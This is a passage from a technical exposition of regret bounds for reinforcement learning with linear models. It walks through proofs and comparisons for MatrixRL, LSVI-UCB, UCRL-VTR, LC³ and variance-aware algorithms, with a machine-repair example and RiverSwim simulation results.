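In a bandit problem, the loss in a round is at most twice the bonus of the chosen action. In an episode of $H$ steps, an overestimate at one step also includes the overestimates at all later steps, so the proof has to show that these add rather than multiply. MatrixRL has the simplest complete proof, because its regression targets do not involve a value function.

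### How MatrixRL plans

At the start of episode $k$, MatrixRL has an estimate $\hat M_k$ of the core matrix, a covariance matrix $\Lambda_k$ with $\lambda = 1$, and the Frobenius-norm confidence set $\mathcal B_k$ of radius $\beta$ around $\hat M_k$. It computes optimistic values backwards from $V_{k,H+1} = 0$:

$$Q_{k,h}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \max_{M\in\mathcal B_k}\phi(s,a)^\top M\,v, \qquad v = \sum_{s'}\psi(s')\,V_{k,h+1}(s').$$

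The value $V_{k,h}(s)$ is the largest $Q_{k,h}(s,a)$ over the actions, clipped to the range from 0 to $H$. During the episode, the agent takes the action with the largest $Q_{k,h}$.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the maximum over the confidence set is exactly $\phi^\top\hat M_kv + \beta w\|v\|$, the ordinary prediction plus a bonus proportional to the width, so the agent can compute it without searching the set. The matrix that attains the maximum can differ from one state and action to the next, so there may be no single model in $\mathcal B_k$ that has all these values. The proof does not require one, and allowing a different matrix for each state and action reduces the computation needed for planning.

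### The proof, step by step

Assume that the true core matrix $M^\star$ lies in $\mathcal B_k$ for every $k$ (the good event). This holds with probability at least $1-\delta$, and Yang and Wang choose $\delta = 1/(KH)$. Total regret never exceeds $HK$, so the case where the assumption fails adds at most $\delta HK = 1$ to the expected regret.

**Optimism.** On the good event, $Q_{k,h} \ge Q_h^\star$ for every state, action and step. The proof goes backwards through the episode. After the last step, both value functions are zero. If $V_{k,h+1} \ge V_{h+1}^\star$ in every state, then, since $M^\star$ is one of the candidates in the maximum,

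$$Q_{k,h}(s,a) \ge r(s,a) + \phi(s,a)^\top M^\star v = r(s,a) + [PV_{k,h+1}](s,a) \ge r(s,a) + [PV_{h+1}^\star](s,a) = Q_h^\star(s,a).$$

The inequality still holds after taking the best action and clipping at $H$, because $V_h^\star$ never exceeds $H$. The last inequality requires the true transition probabilities to be non-negative, but the estimated ones can be negative.

**The one-step error.** Let $\tilde M$ be the matrix that attains the maximum for the action taken. Then

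$$Q_{k,h} - r - PV_{k,h+1} = \phi^\top(\tilde M - M^\star)\,v \le 2\beta w\,\|v\| \le 2C_\psi H\beta w .$$

The factor 2 arises because $\tilde M$ and $M^\star$ can lie on opposite sides of $\hat M_k$. The constant $C_\psi$ comes from assuming that the features keep $\|v\|$ to at most $C_\psi$ times the largest entry of $V$. For the machine, $\|v\|$ is largest when all three states have value $H$. Then $v = (5H, 5H)$, so $C_\psi = 5\sqrt2 \approx 7.1$.

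**The cap.** After clipping, $V_{k,h}$ is at most $H$, while $r + PV_{k,h+1}$ is at least 0. The error $e_{k,h} = V_{k,h} - r - PV_{k,h+1}$ at the visited state is therefore also at most $H$. As long as $2C_\psi\beta \ge 1$, the two bounds combine into

$$e_{k,h} \le 2C_\psi H\beta\,\min(1,w_{k,h}).$$

**Unrolling.** The agent's policy $\pi_k$ takes the same action, so its true value satisfies $V_h^{\pi_k} = r + PV_{h+1}^{\pi_k}$. Subtracting this from the definition of $e_{k,h}$ gives

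$$V_{k,h}(s_h) - V_h^{\pi_k}(s_h) = e_{k,h} + \mathbb E\big[V_{k,h+1}(s_{h+1}) - V_{h+1}^{\pi_k}(s_{h+1})\big].$$

The expectation contains the same difference one step later, with coefficient 1, so the errors add up. Repeating this for all $H$ steps and using optimism at the first one bounds the loss in episode $k$:

$$\ell_k \le V_{k,1}(s_1) - V_1^{\pi_k}(s_1) = \mathbb E\sum_{h=1}^H e_{k,h} \le 2C_\psi H\beta\;\mathbb E\sum_{h=1}^H\min(1,w_{k,h}).$$

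The expectation is over states the agent visits in the real environment. The features of those visits are added to $\Lambda$, so the agent learns about any direction in which it keeps losing reward.

Yang and Wang cap the total error for the episode instead of the error at each step, which leaves a small gap in the proof. The loss is at most $H$ and at most the *expected* sum of errors, but they bound it by the expected value of the capped sum, which can be smaller. If the sum is $10H$ in one episode out of ten and 0 otherwise, its expectation is $H$, but the expectation of the capped sum is only $0.1H$. Jamieson avoids this problem by capping each step, as above.

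**Summing.** The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the lemma for a matrix frozen during each episode give, for features of length at most $L$,

$$\sum_{k,h}\min(1,w_{k,h}) \le \sqrt{T\sum_{k,h}\min(1,w_{k,h}^2)} \le \sqrt{2HT\log\det\Lambda_{K+1}} \le \sqrt{2HTd\log\!\Big(1+\frac{TL^2}d\Big)} .$$

The expected regret is therefore at most

$$1 + 2C_\psi H\beta\sqrt{2HTd\log(1+TL^2/d)} .$$

Since $\beta$ is of order $\sqrt d$ up to logarithms, this is of order $dH^{3/2}\sqrt T$.

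| Factor | Source |
|---|---|
| $H$ | largest possible value of a state |
| $\sqrt d$ | confidence radius |
| $\sqrt d$ | elliptical potential lemma |
| $\sqrt H$ | matrix frozen during each episode |
| $\sqrt T$ | Cauchy–Schwarz inequality over $T$ steps |

The theorem in the paper has $H^2$ in place of $H^{3/2}$. This is weaker by $\sqrt H$ than the result of the derivation in the appendix. (The theorem also has $\sqrt{C_\psi}$ where the derivation gives $C_\psi$, which matters for features like those of the machine.)

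### The determinant enters twice

Both factors of $\sqrt d$ come from $\log\det\Lambda$. The squared radius is of order $\log\det\Lambda$ times another logarithm, because it has to cover the noise in every direction the agent has explored. The sum of squared widths is at most $2H\log\det\Lambda$. Yang and Wang replace $d$ with the effective dimension $\tilde d$ in their kernel version, which allows infinitely many features, and state a bound of order $\tilde dH^2\sqrt T$.

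The $\sqrt H$ from freezing the matrix is avoidable in long runs. The number $m$ of episodes whose squared widths sum to more than 1 stays bounded as $K$ grows. Each of them contributes at most $H^2$ to the bound, since no one-step error exceeds $H$. In the remaining episodes, the squared widths sum to at most $2\log\det\Lambda_{K+1}$, without the factor $H$. Treating the two kinds of episode separately gives

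$$\mathrm{Regret}(K) \le 1 + mH^2 + 2C_\psi H\beta\sqrt{2Td\log(1+TL^2/d)},$$

which is of order $dH\sqrt T$ for large $T$. With $d = H = 10$ and unit-length features, $m$ is at most 78, so the extra term is at most 7,800 however long the agent runs.

The agent needs to know $K$ in advance to set $\beta$. If $K$ is unknown, the agent can run the algorithm for 2 episodes, restart it for 4, then for 8, and so on. The regret bounds for these runs grow like $\sqrt2, \sqrt4, \sqrt8, \dots$, so their sum is at most about 3.4 times the bound for a known $K$. Unknown rewards that are linear in $\phi$ would add regret of order $d\sqrt T$, which Yang and Wang describe as a lower-order term.

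### LSVI-UCB: an extra $\sqrt d$

Jin and colleagues' algorithm for linear MDPs, LSVI-UCB (least-squares value iteration with upper confidence bounds), adds the bonus $\beta w$ directly to its estimate of the reward plus the next value. Optimism, the one-step error of at most $2\beta w$ and the unrolling work as before.

The radius, however, is of order $dH$ instead of $\sqrt dH$, because of the covering argument. With a separate matrix for each step of the episode, the widths at one step sum to at most about $\sqrt{2dK\log K}$ over $K$ episodes, and those at all $H$ steps to at most $H$ times that. The regret is then of order

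$$dH\cdot H\sqrt{dK} = \sqrt{d^3H^4K} = \sqrt{d^3H^3T} .$$

Jin and colleagues bound the regret with high probability, not only on average over runs, so they sum the widths along the path the agent actually took. The difference between this path and its expectation is a martingale, which adds at most $2H\sqrt{T\log(2dT/\delta)}$, less than the main term.

Bounding the one-step error also requires the expected next value to be linear in $\phi$, even though the value function itself is not linear because it contains a maximum and a bonus. Jamieson points out that Bellman completeness, a weaker assumption than a linear MDP, is not enough for this. It guarantees linearity only when the next-step values come from a linear action-value function, and the agent's values do not because they include the bonus.

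To see how the bonus works in the machine example, suppose every episode starts with a broken machine. The owner has already repaired a good machine 24 times and run a broken one 3 times. For simplicity, let every observed value equal its mean. The ridge estimate is then $(0.864,\,0.15)$, with $\beta = 2.63$ as before.

| Action on broken machine | Prediction | Width | Prediction plus bonus | True value |
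|---|---|---|---|---|
| run | 0.15 | 0.50 | 1.46 | 0.20 |
| repair | 0.51 | 0.27 | 1.21 | 0.55 |

In each of seven episodes, the owner runs the machine because running has the larger width, and loses 0.35. The width for running then falls to 0.30, and repairing looks better. The total loss is 2.45, while the bounds $2\beta w$ for those episodes add up to 14.6.

### UCRL-VTR: one model for the whole episode

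UCRL-VTR, the algorithm of Ayoub and colleagues, uses value-targeted regression. In each episode, it picks the single model in its confidence set under which the best policy has the highest value, and it follows that policy. The true model is also in the set, so the chosen model's optimal value is at least $V_1^\star$, and proving optimism requires no induction.

In a linear mixture model, the one-step error is at most $2\beta w$, where $w$ is the width of the vector $X$ of expected next values. The agent uses the same vectors in its next regression, so the elliptical potential lemma applies to them. The radius $\beta$ is of order $\sqrt dH$ because the proof needs no covering of value functions, and the widths sum to about $\sqrt{dT}$ in long runs. Multiplying the two gives regret of order $dH\sqrt T$.

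The abstract of Ayoub and colleagues' paper gives a regret bound of $d\sqrt{H^3T}$ for $T$ steps. The corollary for linear mixtures gives $d\sqrt{H^3K}$ for $K$ episodes, which equals $dH\sqrt T$. The general theorem supports the smaller bound, assuming that the same transition law applies at every step of the episode. If the law changes from step to step, Ayoub and colleagues expect an additional factor of $\sqrt H$, which would give $dH^{3/2}\sqrt T$.

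Their general theorem also covers models that are not linear in any parameter. Two quantities then replace the determinant. The logarithm of a covering number of the model class determines the radius, and the eluder dimension, introduced by Russo and Van Roy, limits how often predictions can be uncertain. An input is $\varepsilon$-independent of earlier inputs if two functions in the class differ by more than $\varepsilon$ on it even though their squared differences on the earlier inputs sum to at most $\varepsilon^2$. The eluder dimension at scale $\varepsilon$ is the length of the longest sequence in which, for some fixed $\varepsilon' \ge \varepsilon$, every input is $\varepsilon'$-independent of its predecessors. For linear mixtures, both quantities are of order $d$ up to logarithms, so each again contributes a factor of $\sqrt d$ to the regret bound.

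To plan with one model for the whole episode, the agent has to search over models and policies jointly, which Ayoub and colleagues describe as computationally intractable in general. For models with a core matrix, they point to Yang and Wang's efficient planning method. They also suggest loosening the confidence set or allowing a different model at each step.

### LC³: unbounded costs

For the model with Gaussian noise, Kakade and colleagues measure performance by cost instead of reward. Their algorithm LC³ (Lower Confidence-based Continuous Control) chooses the policy and the matrix $W$ in the confidence set that together give the lowest expected cost. Since this minimization is NP-hard in general, they assume an oracle that solves it and analyse only how much data the agent needs.

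Costs in control problems are often unbounded. A quadratic cost, for example, grows without limit as the state moves away from its target, so an argument that multiplies by a largest value $H$ is unavailable. Kakade and colleagues use the noise instead. If two Gaussians with standard deviation $\sigma$ have means that are $\|\Delta\|$ apart, the expectations of a non-negative function $J$ differ by at most

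$$\sqrt{\mathbb E[J^2]}\;\min(1,\,\|\Delta\|/\sigma).$$

This requires $J$ to have a finite second moment, but not to be bounded. Let $V_{\max}$ be an upper limit on the expected square of an episode's total cost, over all policies. On the good event, the expected loss in an episode is then at most

$$\sqrt{HV_{\max}}\;\sqrt{\mathbb E\sum_{h=1}^H\min\!\Big(1,\,\frac{4\beta^2w_{k,h}^2}{\sigma^2}\Big)} .$$

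The sum inside the root is at most $\max(4\beta^2/\sigma^2,\,H)$ times $\min(1,\sum_hw_{k,h}^2)$. The lemma with one cap per episode bounds the total of the latter terms by twice the information gain $\mathcal I$. The squared radius is of order $\sigma^2(\mathcal I + m + \log K)$ for a state with $m$ coordinates, and the regret is at most of order

$$\sqrt{V_{\max}HK\;\mathcal I\,(\mathcal I + m + \log K + H)} .$$

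The information gain appears twice in the bound, for the same reason that the determinant does in MatrixRL. With $d$ features, costs between 0 and 1, and $H \le d+m$, the bound becomes $H\sqrt{d(d+m)T}$ up to logarithmic factors. For the linear quadratic regulator with $d$ state variables and $d$ control variables, where costs are unbounded, Kakade and colleagues state a bound of order $d^2H\sqrt T$ when $d > H$.

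The bound improves when the best policy has low cost. Suppose the root mean square of the total cost is at most $\alpha$ times its mean for every policy. The leading term of the bound is then proportional to $\alpha J^\star$ instead of $\sqrt{V_{\max}}$, where $J^\star$ is an upper limit on the cost of the best policy. The remaining term grows only logarithmically with $K$. For the linear quadratic regulator with linear controllers, $\alpha = \sqrt3$.

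### The four bounds compared

All entries omit constants and logarithms. The fifth column gives the number of steps after which the bound falls below $T$, for $d = H = 10$ and, in LC³, $m = 10$.

| Algorithm | Model | Radius | Regret | Steps needed | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MatrixRL | core matrix, same law at each step | $\sqrt d$ | $dH^{3/2}\sqrt T$ | 100,000 | closed-form bonus; sums over states, which sampling can approximate |
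| LSVI-UCB | linear MDP, law may differ by step | $dH$ | $\sqrt{d^3H^3T}$ | 1,000,000 | $d^2AKT$ operations for $A$ actions |
| UCRL-VTR | linear mixture, same law at each step | $\sqrt dH$ | $dH\sqrt T$ | 10,000 | optimistic planning, intractable in general |
| LC³ | Gaussian noise, same law at each step | $\sigma\sqrt{d+m}$ | $H\sqrt{d(d+m)T}$ | 20,000 | assumed planning oracle |

For LSVI-UCB, $\sqrt{d^3H^3T}$ is below the trivial bound $T$ only when $T$ exceeds $d^3H^3$, which is a million steps in the example. With two actions, the algorithm needs on the order of $2\times10^{13}$ operations to run that many steps.

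Including the omitted constants greatly increases the number of steps before the bound falls below $T$. With the radius $\beta = 3dH\sqrt{\log(2dT/\delta)}$ from the earlier example and $\delta = 0.05$, the main term $2\beta H\sqrt{2dK\log(1+K/d)}$ falls below $T$ only after about 44 billion steps. The algorithm may learn much sooner than the bound guarantees.

The step counts are also not directly comparable, because a problem with a core matrix of $d = 10$ has $d = 100$ when written as a mixture. UCRL-VTR's bound then requires a million steps for that problem, ten times as many as MatrixRL's.

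### When the model is only approximately linear

If the transition law and the rewards are only within $\zeta$ of linear ones, the regret bound of Jin and colleagues gains a term of order $\zeta dHT$. This term comes mainly from a larger bonus. The agent uses the radius

$$\beta_k = c\,H\big(d\sqrt{\log(2dT/\delta)} + \zeta\sqrt{dk}\big)$$

in episode $k$, so it has to know $\zeta$ or an upper bound on it. At each step of the episode, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the sum of the additional bonuses by

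$$\Big(\sum_{k=1}^K\zeta^2H^2dk\Big)^{1/2}\Big(\sum_{k=1}^Kw_{k,h}^2\Big)^{1/2} \approx \zeta H\sqrt d\,K\cdot\sqrt d = \zeta dHK,$$

up to constants and logarithms. Over $H$ steps, this comes to $\zeta dH^2K = \zeta dHT$. Even with the larger bonus, the estimates are optimistic only up to an error of $4H^2\zeta$, and the one-step errors in an episode contribute another $4H^2\zeta$. Together these add at most $8\zeta HT$.

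More data cannot remove the problem, because no parameter fits the true law. Suppose the true expected next values are 0.60 for running a good machine and 0.50 for repairing a broken one. The two have the same features, so a linear model must predict the same value for both. If the owner does both equally often and the other rows of the table are exactly linear, the estimate converges to 0.55. More observations reduce the noise around 0.55, but the error of 0.05 remains. If another treatment for a broken machine were worth 0.52, an owner who relied on these estimates would still choose repair and lose 0.02 in every episode.

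The guarantee therefore allows an average loss of order $\zeta dH$ per step. It is informative only if $\zeta$ is below about $1/(dH)$, which is 0.01 for $d = H = 10$. With $\zeta = 0.001$, it allows a loss of about 0.1 per step, a tenth of the largest possible reward. The term $\zeta dHT$ exceeds $\sqrt{d^3H^3T}$ after $dH/\zeta^2$ steps, which is 100 million in this example. Ayoub and colleagues note that a larger radius would extend their bounds to misspecified models, but leave the details to future work.

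### From regret to a sample count

Often the aim is to find one good policy and then stop learning. A policy is $\varepsilon$-optimal if its value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. A regret bound limits the total loss of all $K$ policies the agent tried, but any single policy, including the last, may be poor.

The standard solution is to pick one of the $K$ policies uniformly at random. If every episode starts in the same state, its expected loss is $\mathrm{Regret}(K)/K$. By Markov's inequality, the loss is at most three times this average with probability at least $2/3$. For LSVI-UCB, the average is

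$$\frac{\sqrt{d^3H^4K}}K = \sqrt{\frac{d^3H^4}K},$$

which falls to $\varepsilon$ after $K = d^3H^4/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, or $d^3H^5/\varepsilon^2$ steps, again up to constants and logarithms. Jin and colleagues state $d^3H^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes and $d^3H^4/\varepsilon^2$ samples, which is a factor of $H$ fewer than their regret bound implies.

For $d = H = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 1$ (a tenth of the largest possible value), LSVI-UCB needs 10 million episodes by this count. By the same conversion, MatrixRL needs $d^2H^4/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, or one million, and UCRL-VTR needs $d^2H^3/\varepsilon^2$, or 100,000. Halving $\varepsilon$ quadruples each number. If the model is misspecified, the policy's loss can exceed $\varepsilon$ by an amount of order $\zeta dH^2$.

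An agent with a simulator can request a transition from any state and action, so it can learn about a state without first reaching it. Jamieson gives a sample count of order $d^2H^5/\varepsilon^2$ for this setting, which is smaller than LSVI-UCB's number of steps by a factor of $d$.

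## How tight the bounds are, and what simulations show

When the transition law may change from step to step, the regret bound is of order $dH^{3/2}\sqrt T$ for UCRL-VTR and $\sqrt{d^3H^3T}$ for LSVI-UCB. Better algorithms or better proofs might reduce these upper bounds, but a lower bound limits how far.

### Two hard problems

For linear bandits, the lower bound on regret is of order $d\sqrt T$. Ayoub and colleagues quote it from Rusmevichientong and Tsitsiklis, whose actions are the vectors on the unit sphere. The argument is easier to follow if each action $a$ is a vector in $\{-1,1\}^d$. Suppose its mean reward is $\mu^\top a$, where each $\mu_i$ is either $\Delta$ or $-\Delta$. The best action has the same signs as $\mu$, and each wrong sign adds $2\Delta$ to the regret per round.

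If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, then after $T$ rounds the agent can estimate each $\mu_i$ with a standard error of about $\sigma/\sqrt T$ at best. An opponent can set $\Delta$ to a fixed fraction of this error, and the agent will still have a constant share of the signs wrong at the end. The regret is then of order $d\Delta T$, or $\sigma d\sqrt T$. With a larger $\Delta$, each mistake would add more regret, but the agent would learn the signs sooner.

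Zhou, Gu and Szepesvári (2020), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture Markov Decision Processes*, chain $H$ such problems into one episode. The agent starts in state 1. In state $h$, it chooses an action $a$, a vector of $d-1$ signs, and moves to a goal state with probability $1/H + \mu_h^\top a$ and otherwise to state $h+1$. It stays in the goal state once there and collects a reward of 1 per step, while the other states give no reward. The entries of $\mu_h$ are $\pm1/\sqrt{32HK}$, with separate unknown signs for each step.

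Each of the first $H/2$ steps is then a bandit problem with about $K$ rounds, because the agent still reaches state $H/2$ without having entered the goal in about 61% of episodes. Entering the goal is worth at least about $H/2$, and whether it happens has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt H$. The noise in the payoff is therefore of order $\sqrt H$, and the regret from one step is of order $d\sqrt{HK}$. Adding up $H/2$ steps gives

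$$d\sqrt{H^3K} = dH\sqrt T .$$

Zhou and colleagues show that one additional feature turns this problem into a linear MDP, so the same lower bound applies there.

With $d = H = 10$ and 10,000 episodes, the agent has 512 actions at each step, and the probability of reaching the goal ranges only from 0.095 to 0.105 depending on its choice. An agent that guesses every sign at random loses about 0.13 per episode, or 1,300 in total. Since $dH\sqrt T$ is about 31,600, the lower bound holds here only with a constant of about $1/24$ or less. Matching upper and lower bounds in this literature grow at the same rate, but they can still differ by a large factor.

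UCRL-VTR's bound is thus a factor of $\sqrt H$ above the lower bound, and LSVI-UCB's is a factor of $\sqrt{dH}$ above it. Hu and colleagues trace the $\sqrt H$ to exploration bonuses that depend on the range of the values rather than their variance. The extra $\sqrt d$ in LSVI-UCB's bound comes from the covering argument.

### Weighting observations by their variance

Ordinary ridge regression treats all observations as equally reliable. For the machine with day-two values of 1, 0.5 and 0, the value after repairing a good machine has variance 0.04, and the value after running a good machine has variance 0.1725. An observation of a repair should therefore count about four times as much as an observation of a run.

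Weighted ridge regression divides each squared error by an upper bound $\bar\sigma_i^2$ on the variance of that observation:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta\;\sum_i\frac{(y_i-X_i^\top\theta)^2}{\bar\sigma_i^2}+\lambda\|\theta\|^2 = \Lambda^{-1}\sum_i\frac{y_iX_i}{\bar\sigma_i^2}, \qquad \Lambda = \lambda I+\sum_i\frac{X_iX_i^\top}{\bar\sigma_i^2}.$$

This is ordinary ridge regression on the rescaled data $X_i/\bar\sigma_i$ and $y_i/\bar\sigma_i$, so the elliptical potential lemma applies to the rescaled features.

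The confidence radius also has to use the variance. For noise of size at most $R$ and variance at most $\sigma^2$, and features of length at most $L$, Zhou and colleagues prove that after $n$ observations the noise part of the radius is at most

$$8\sigma\sqrt{d\,\log\!\Big(1+\frac{nL^2}{d\lambda}\Big)\log\frac{4n^2}\delta}+4R\log\frac{4n^2}\delta .$$

Up to logarithms, the new expression is $\sigma\sqrt d+R$, whereas the self-normalised bound of 2011 gives $R\sqrt d$. The new expression has large constants, and for the owner's 27 observations of the machine it is about 59, compared with 1.63 for the noise part of the older bound.

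For linear mixture models, Zhou and colleagues build this into an algorithm named UCRL-VTR+. It needs the variance of the next value, which it can estimate because

$$\mathrm{Var}[V(s')] = \mathbb E[V(s')^2]-\big(\mathbb E[V(s')]\big)^2$$

and both expectations are linear in the unknown weights. A second regression, with $V(s')^2$ as the target, estimates the first of them. When the owner runs a good machine, for example, the two expectations are 0.475 and 0.55, and $0.475-0.55^2 = 0.1725$. The algorithm adds a margin for its estimation error, so that $\bar\sigma^2$ is an upper bound with high probability. It also keeps $\bar\sigma$ at or above $H/\sqrt d$. The rescaled noise then has variance at most 1 and size of order $\sqrt d$, so the radius is of order $\sqrt d$, without the factor $H$ in UCRL-VTR's radius.

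The factor $H$ reappears in the bonuses, but in a more favourable form. A bonus is $\beta\bar\sigma$ times the width of the rescaled feature vector. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the lemma, with a separate matrix for each step, the bonuses sum to at most about

$$\beta\sqrt{dH\sum_{k,h}\bar\sigma_{k,h}^2}\;\approx\; d\sqrt{H\sum_{k,h}\bar\sigma_{k,h}^2}.$$

Since each value lies between 0 and $H$, a crude bound on the sum of variances is of order $H^2\cdot HK$, which gives $dH^{3/2}\sqrt T$ again. The law of total variance improves on this. For a fixed policy $\pi$ and known rewards, repeated use of the Bellman equation gives

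$$\sum_{h=1}^Hr_h-V_1^\pi(s_1) = \sum_{h=1}^H\Big(V_{h+1}^\pi(s_{h+1})-[P_hV_{h+1}^\pi](s_h,a_h)\Big).$$

Each term on the right has mean zero given everything before it, so the terms are uncorrelated and their variances add up to the variance of the total reward. That total lies between 0 and $H$, so its variance is at most $H^2/4$. If the first action alone decides whether the agent earns 0 or $H$, the first term can have variance $H^2/4$, but the later terms then have zero variance.

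The variances in all $K$ episodes thus sum to order $H^2K$ instead of $H^3K$, and the regret falls to order $d\sqrt{H^3K} = dH\sqrt T$. (The agent's value estimates differ from the true values of its policy, which adds lower-order terms.) The full bound for UCRL-VTR+ is

$$\sqrt{d^2H^2+dH^3}\,\sqrt T+d^2H^3+d^3H^2,$$

up to logarithms. The $dH^3$ comes from the minimum value of $\bar\sigma$. The bound therefore matches the lower bound only if $d\ge H$ and $T$ is at least $d^4H^2+d^3H^3$, which is two million steps for $d=H=10$.

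UCRL-VTR+ is also easier to run than UCRL-VTR because it allows a different optimistic parameter for each state and action, as MatrixRL does. For mixtures whose known laws factor into state features and state-action features, its running time is proportional to $T$ and polynomial in $d$ if the agent can quickly sum those features over next states.

In a bandit with reward noise of size $R$, the same weighting reduces the regret from $Rd\sqrt T$ to

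$$R\sqrt{dT}+d\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_t\sigma_t^2}.$$

With $d=10$, $R=1$ and a standard deviation of 0.1 in every round, this is about $4.2\sqrt T$ instead of $10\sqrt T$. The first term remains even without noise. Later algorithms remove it by also giving less weight to observations with large widths, so that no single observation moves the estimate too far.

### Linear MDPs and a corrected proof

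In a linear MDP, better weights do not help by themselves, because the covering argument still enlarges the radius. The solution is to split the value estimate $\hat V$:

$$\hat V = V^\star+(\hat V-V^\star).$$

The optimal value $V^\star$ is a fixed function, though unknown to the agent, so only the difference $\hat V-V^\star$ needs covering. The variance of this difference shrinks as the estimates improve, so the additional factors of $d$ multiply a small quantity and affect only lower-order terms.

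To choose its weights, the agent needs an upper bound on the difference. It computes a pessimistic estimate $\check V$ by subtracting a bonus, so that $\check V\le V^\star\le\hat V$ with high probability. It also never raises $\hat V$ or lowers $\check V$ between episodes. If the two differ by 2 in episode 100, the error of $\hat V$ is therefore at most 2 in that episode and every later one, and the weights already assigned remain valid.

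Hu and colleagues published a proof along these lines at a conference in 2022, but it contained an error in the construction of the optimistic value function. The teams behind two other algorithms, LSVI-UCB++ and VOQL, independently found the error and gave their own proofs of regret of order $dH\sqrt T$. In an erratum, Hu and colleagues acknowledge those two proofs as the first to reach the optimal rate. Their corrected proof, which uses the rare-switching value function, reaches the same rate.

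### The bounds in 2026

*Efficient Variance-Aware Reinforcement Learning in Time-Inhomogeneous Linear MDPs* (2026) compares these algorithms and adds a new one, VA-LSVI-UCB++. The table shows its comparison of worst-case bounds in terms of $T$, omitting constants and logarithms. The last column gives the number of steps after which each bound falls below $T$ when $d=H=10$.

| Algorithm | Model | Regret bound | Steps needed |
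|---|---|---|---|
| UCRL-VTR+ | linear mixture | $\sqrt{d^2H^2+dH^3}\sqrt T+d^2H^3+d^3H^2$ | 270,000 |
| ELEANOR (no efficient implementation) | linear MDP | $dH^{3/2}\sqrt T$ | 100,000 |
| LSVI-UCB | linear MDP | $\sqrt{d^3H^3T}$ | 1 million |
| LSVI-UCB++ | linear MDP | $dH\sqrt T+d^7H^8$ | $10^{15}$ |
| VARA, HEAVY-LSVI-UCB | linear MDP | $dH\sqrt T+d^{3.5}H^{2.5}T^{1/4}+d^5H^4$ | 1.2 billion |
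| VA-LSVI-UCB++ | linear MDP | $dH\sqrt T+d^5H^4$ | 1 billion |

The leading term $dH\sqrt T$ is optimal, but the constant terms dominate until $T$ is very large. In this example, the bound for VA-LSVI-UCB++ becomes smaller than the bound for plain LSVI-UCB only after about $1.2\times10^{12}$ steps, and the bound for LSVI-UCB++ does so only after about $10^{24}$ steps. The optimality results for linear MDPs are therefore little help in choosing an algorithm for a problem of ordinary size.

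VA-LSVI-UCB++ has a practical advantage in running time. It recomputes its policy on the order of $dH\log K$ times, and its running time grows like $K$, while LSVI-UCB's grows like $K^2$.

Its bound also improves when the environment is predictable. Let $\mathrm{Var}^\star$ be the sum, over all steps the agent takes, of the variance of the optimal value of the next state. Let $\mathrm{Var}^\pi$ be the same sum for the values of the policies it follows. The regret is at most of order

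$$d\sqrt{H\min(\mathrm{Var}^\star,\mathrm{Var}^\pi)}+d^5H^4 .$$

In a deterministic environment both variances are zero, and the regret stays below a constant, up to logarithmic factors. The bound for LSVI-UCB++ still grows like $\sqrt T$ there, because its analysis treats every observation as having variance at least $H$. Over $KH$ steps, this minimum adds $H^2K$ to the sum of variances. VA-LSVI-UCB++ lowers the minimum to $H^2/K$, which adds only $H^3$ however long the agent runs. To do so, it splits off the fixed function for the pessimistic estimate and the squared values, as well as for the optimistic estimate. This shrinks two of its confidence radii by a factor of $dH$.

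The optimal rate is different if the same transition law applies at every step. A bandit problem whose outcome determines the reward for the rest of the episode gives a lower bound of order $dH\sqrt K$, which is smaller than $dH\sqrt T$ by a factor of $\sqrt H$. For linear mixtures, the 2026 paper cites a computationally efficient algorithm by Zhou and Gu that reaches this rate. For linear MDPs, it cites a bound equivalent to $d^{5.5}H\sqrt K$ for an algorithm that is not computationally efficient, so the optimal dependence on $d$ is still far from settled.

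For linear mixtures, the term $dH\sqrt T$ remains when an adversary changes the rewards between episodes and the agent sees the full reward function afterwards. *Near-Optimal Dynamic Regret for Adversarial Linear Mixture MDPs* (Li, Zhao and Zhou, 2024) proves matching upper and lower bounds for this case. Both bounds include a second term that grows with how much the comparison policies change.

### When the best action is clearly better

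The problems above are hard because they have actions that are almost equally good. If every suboptimal action is worse than the best one by at least a fixed gap, regret can grow logarithmically.

For a bandit, this follows from the lemma in one line. The loss $\ell_t$ in a round is either zero or at least the gap, so $\ell_t\le\ell_t^2/\mathrm{gap}$. It is also at most $2\beta w_t$. If no width exceeds 1, then

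$$\sum_t\ell_t\le\frac{4\beta^2}{\mathrm{gap}}\sum_tw_t^2\le\frac{8\beta^2}{\mathrm{gap}}\,\log\frac{\det\Lambda_T}{\det\Lambda_0},$$

which is of order $d^2(\log T)^2/\mathrm{gap}$. The factor $\sqrt T$ in the usual bound came from converting squared widths into widths, and this argument uses the squares directly.

*Logarithmic Regret for Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (He, Zhou and Gu, 2020) extends this kind of result to episodes. The gap of an action is $V_h^\star(s)-Q_h^\star(s,a)$, and the bounds use the smallest nonzero gap over all states, actions and steps, written $\mathrm{gap}$. In the machine example this is 0.15, the loss from repairing a worn machine on day one. The paper proves regret of order $d^3H^5\log T/\mathrm{gap}$ for LSVI-UCB, and $d^2H^5(\log T)^3/\mathrm{gap}$ for a version of UCRL-VTR that allows a different transition law at each step.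 Neither algorithm needs the gap as an input.

These bounds improve on the $\sqrt{T}$ bounds only after many steps. For the machine, with $d=H=2$ and a gap of 0.15, the logarithmic bound for LSVI-UCB falls below $\sqrt{d^3H^3T}$ only after about 12 million steps, ignoring constants. The logarithmic bound also leaves much room for improvement, since He and colleagues prove a lower bound of order $dH/\mathrm{gap}$.

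### Value targets and optimism in simulation

Ayoub and colleagues tested which parts of UCRL-VTR matter in practice. They compared value-targeted regression with ordinary model fitting, which estimates next-state probabilities from frequencies. They combined each with either optimism or $\varepsilon$-greedy exploration, in which the agent takes a random action with small probability $\varepsilon$. They averaged results over 10 runs for the optimistic algorithms and 30 for the others, and chose the best $\varepsilon$ they found for one of the two environments.

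That environment was RiverSwim, a chain of states in which the agent can swim left with the current or right against it. Swimming left always works, while swimming right usually leaves the agent where it is. The left end gives a small reward and the right end a large one, so the agent has to try swimming right many times before it discovers the large reward.

| States | $H$ | Parameters $d$ | Best value per episode | Largest loss in 100,000 episodes | $dH\sqrt T$ |
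|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 18 | 5.72 | 572,000 | 237,000 |
| 4 | 16 | 32 | 5.66 | 566,000 | 648,000 |
| 5 | 20 | 50 | 5.60 | 560,000 | 1,414,000 |

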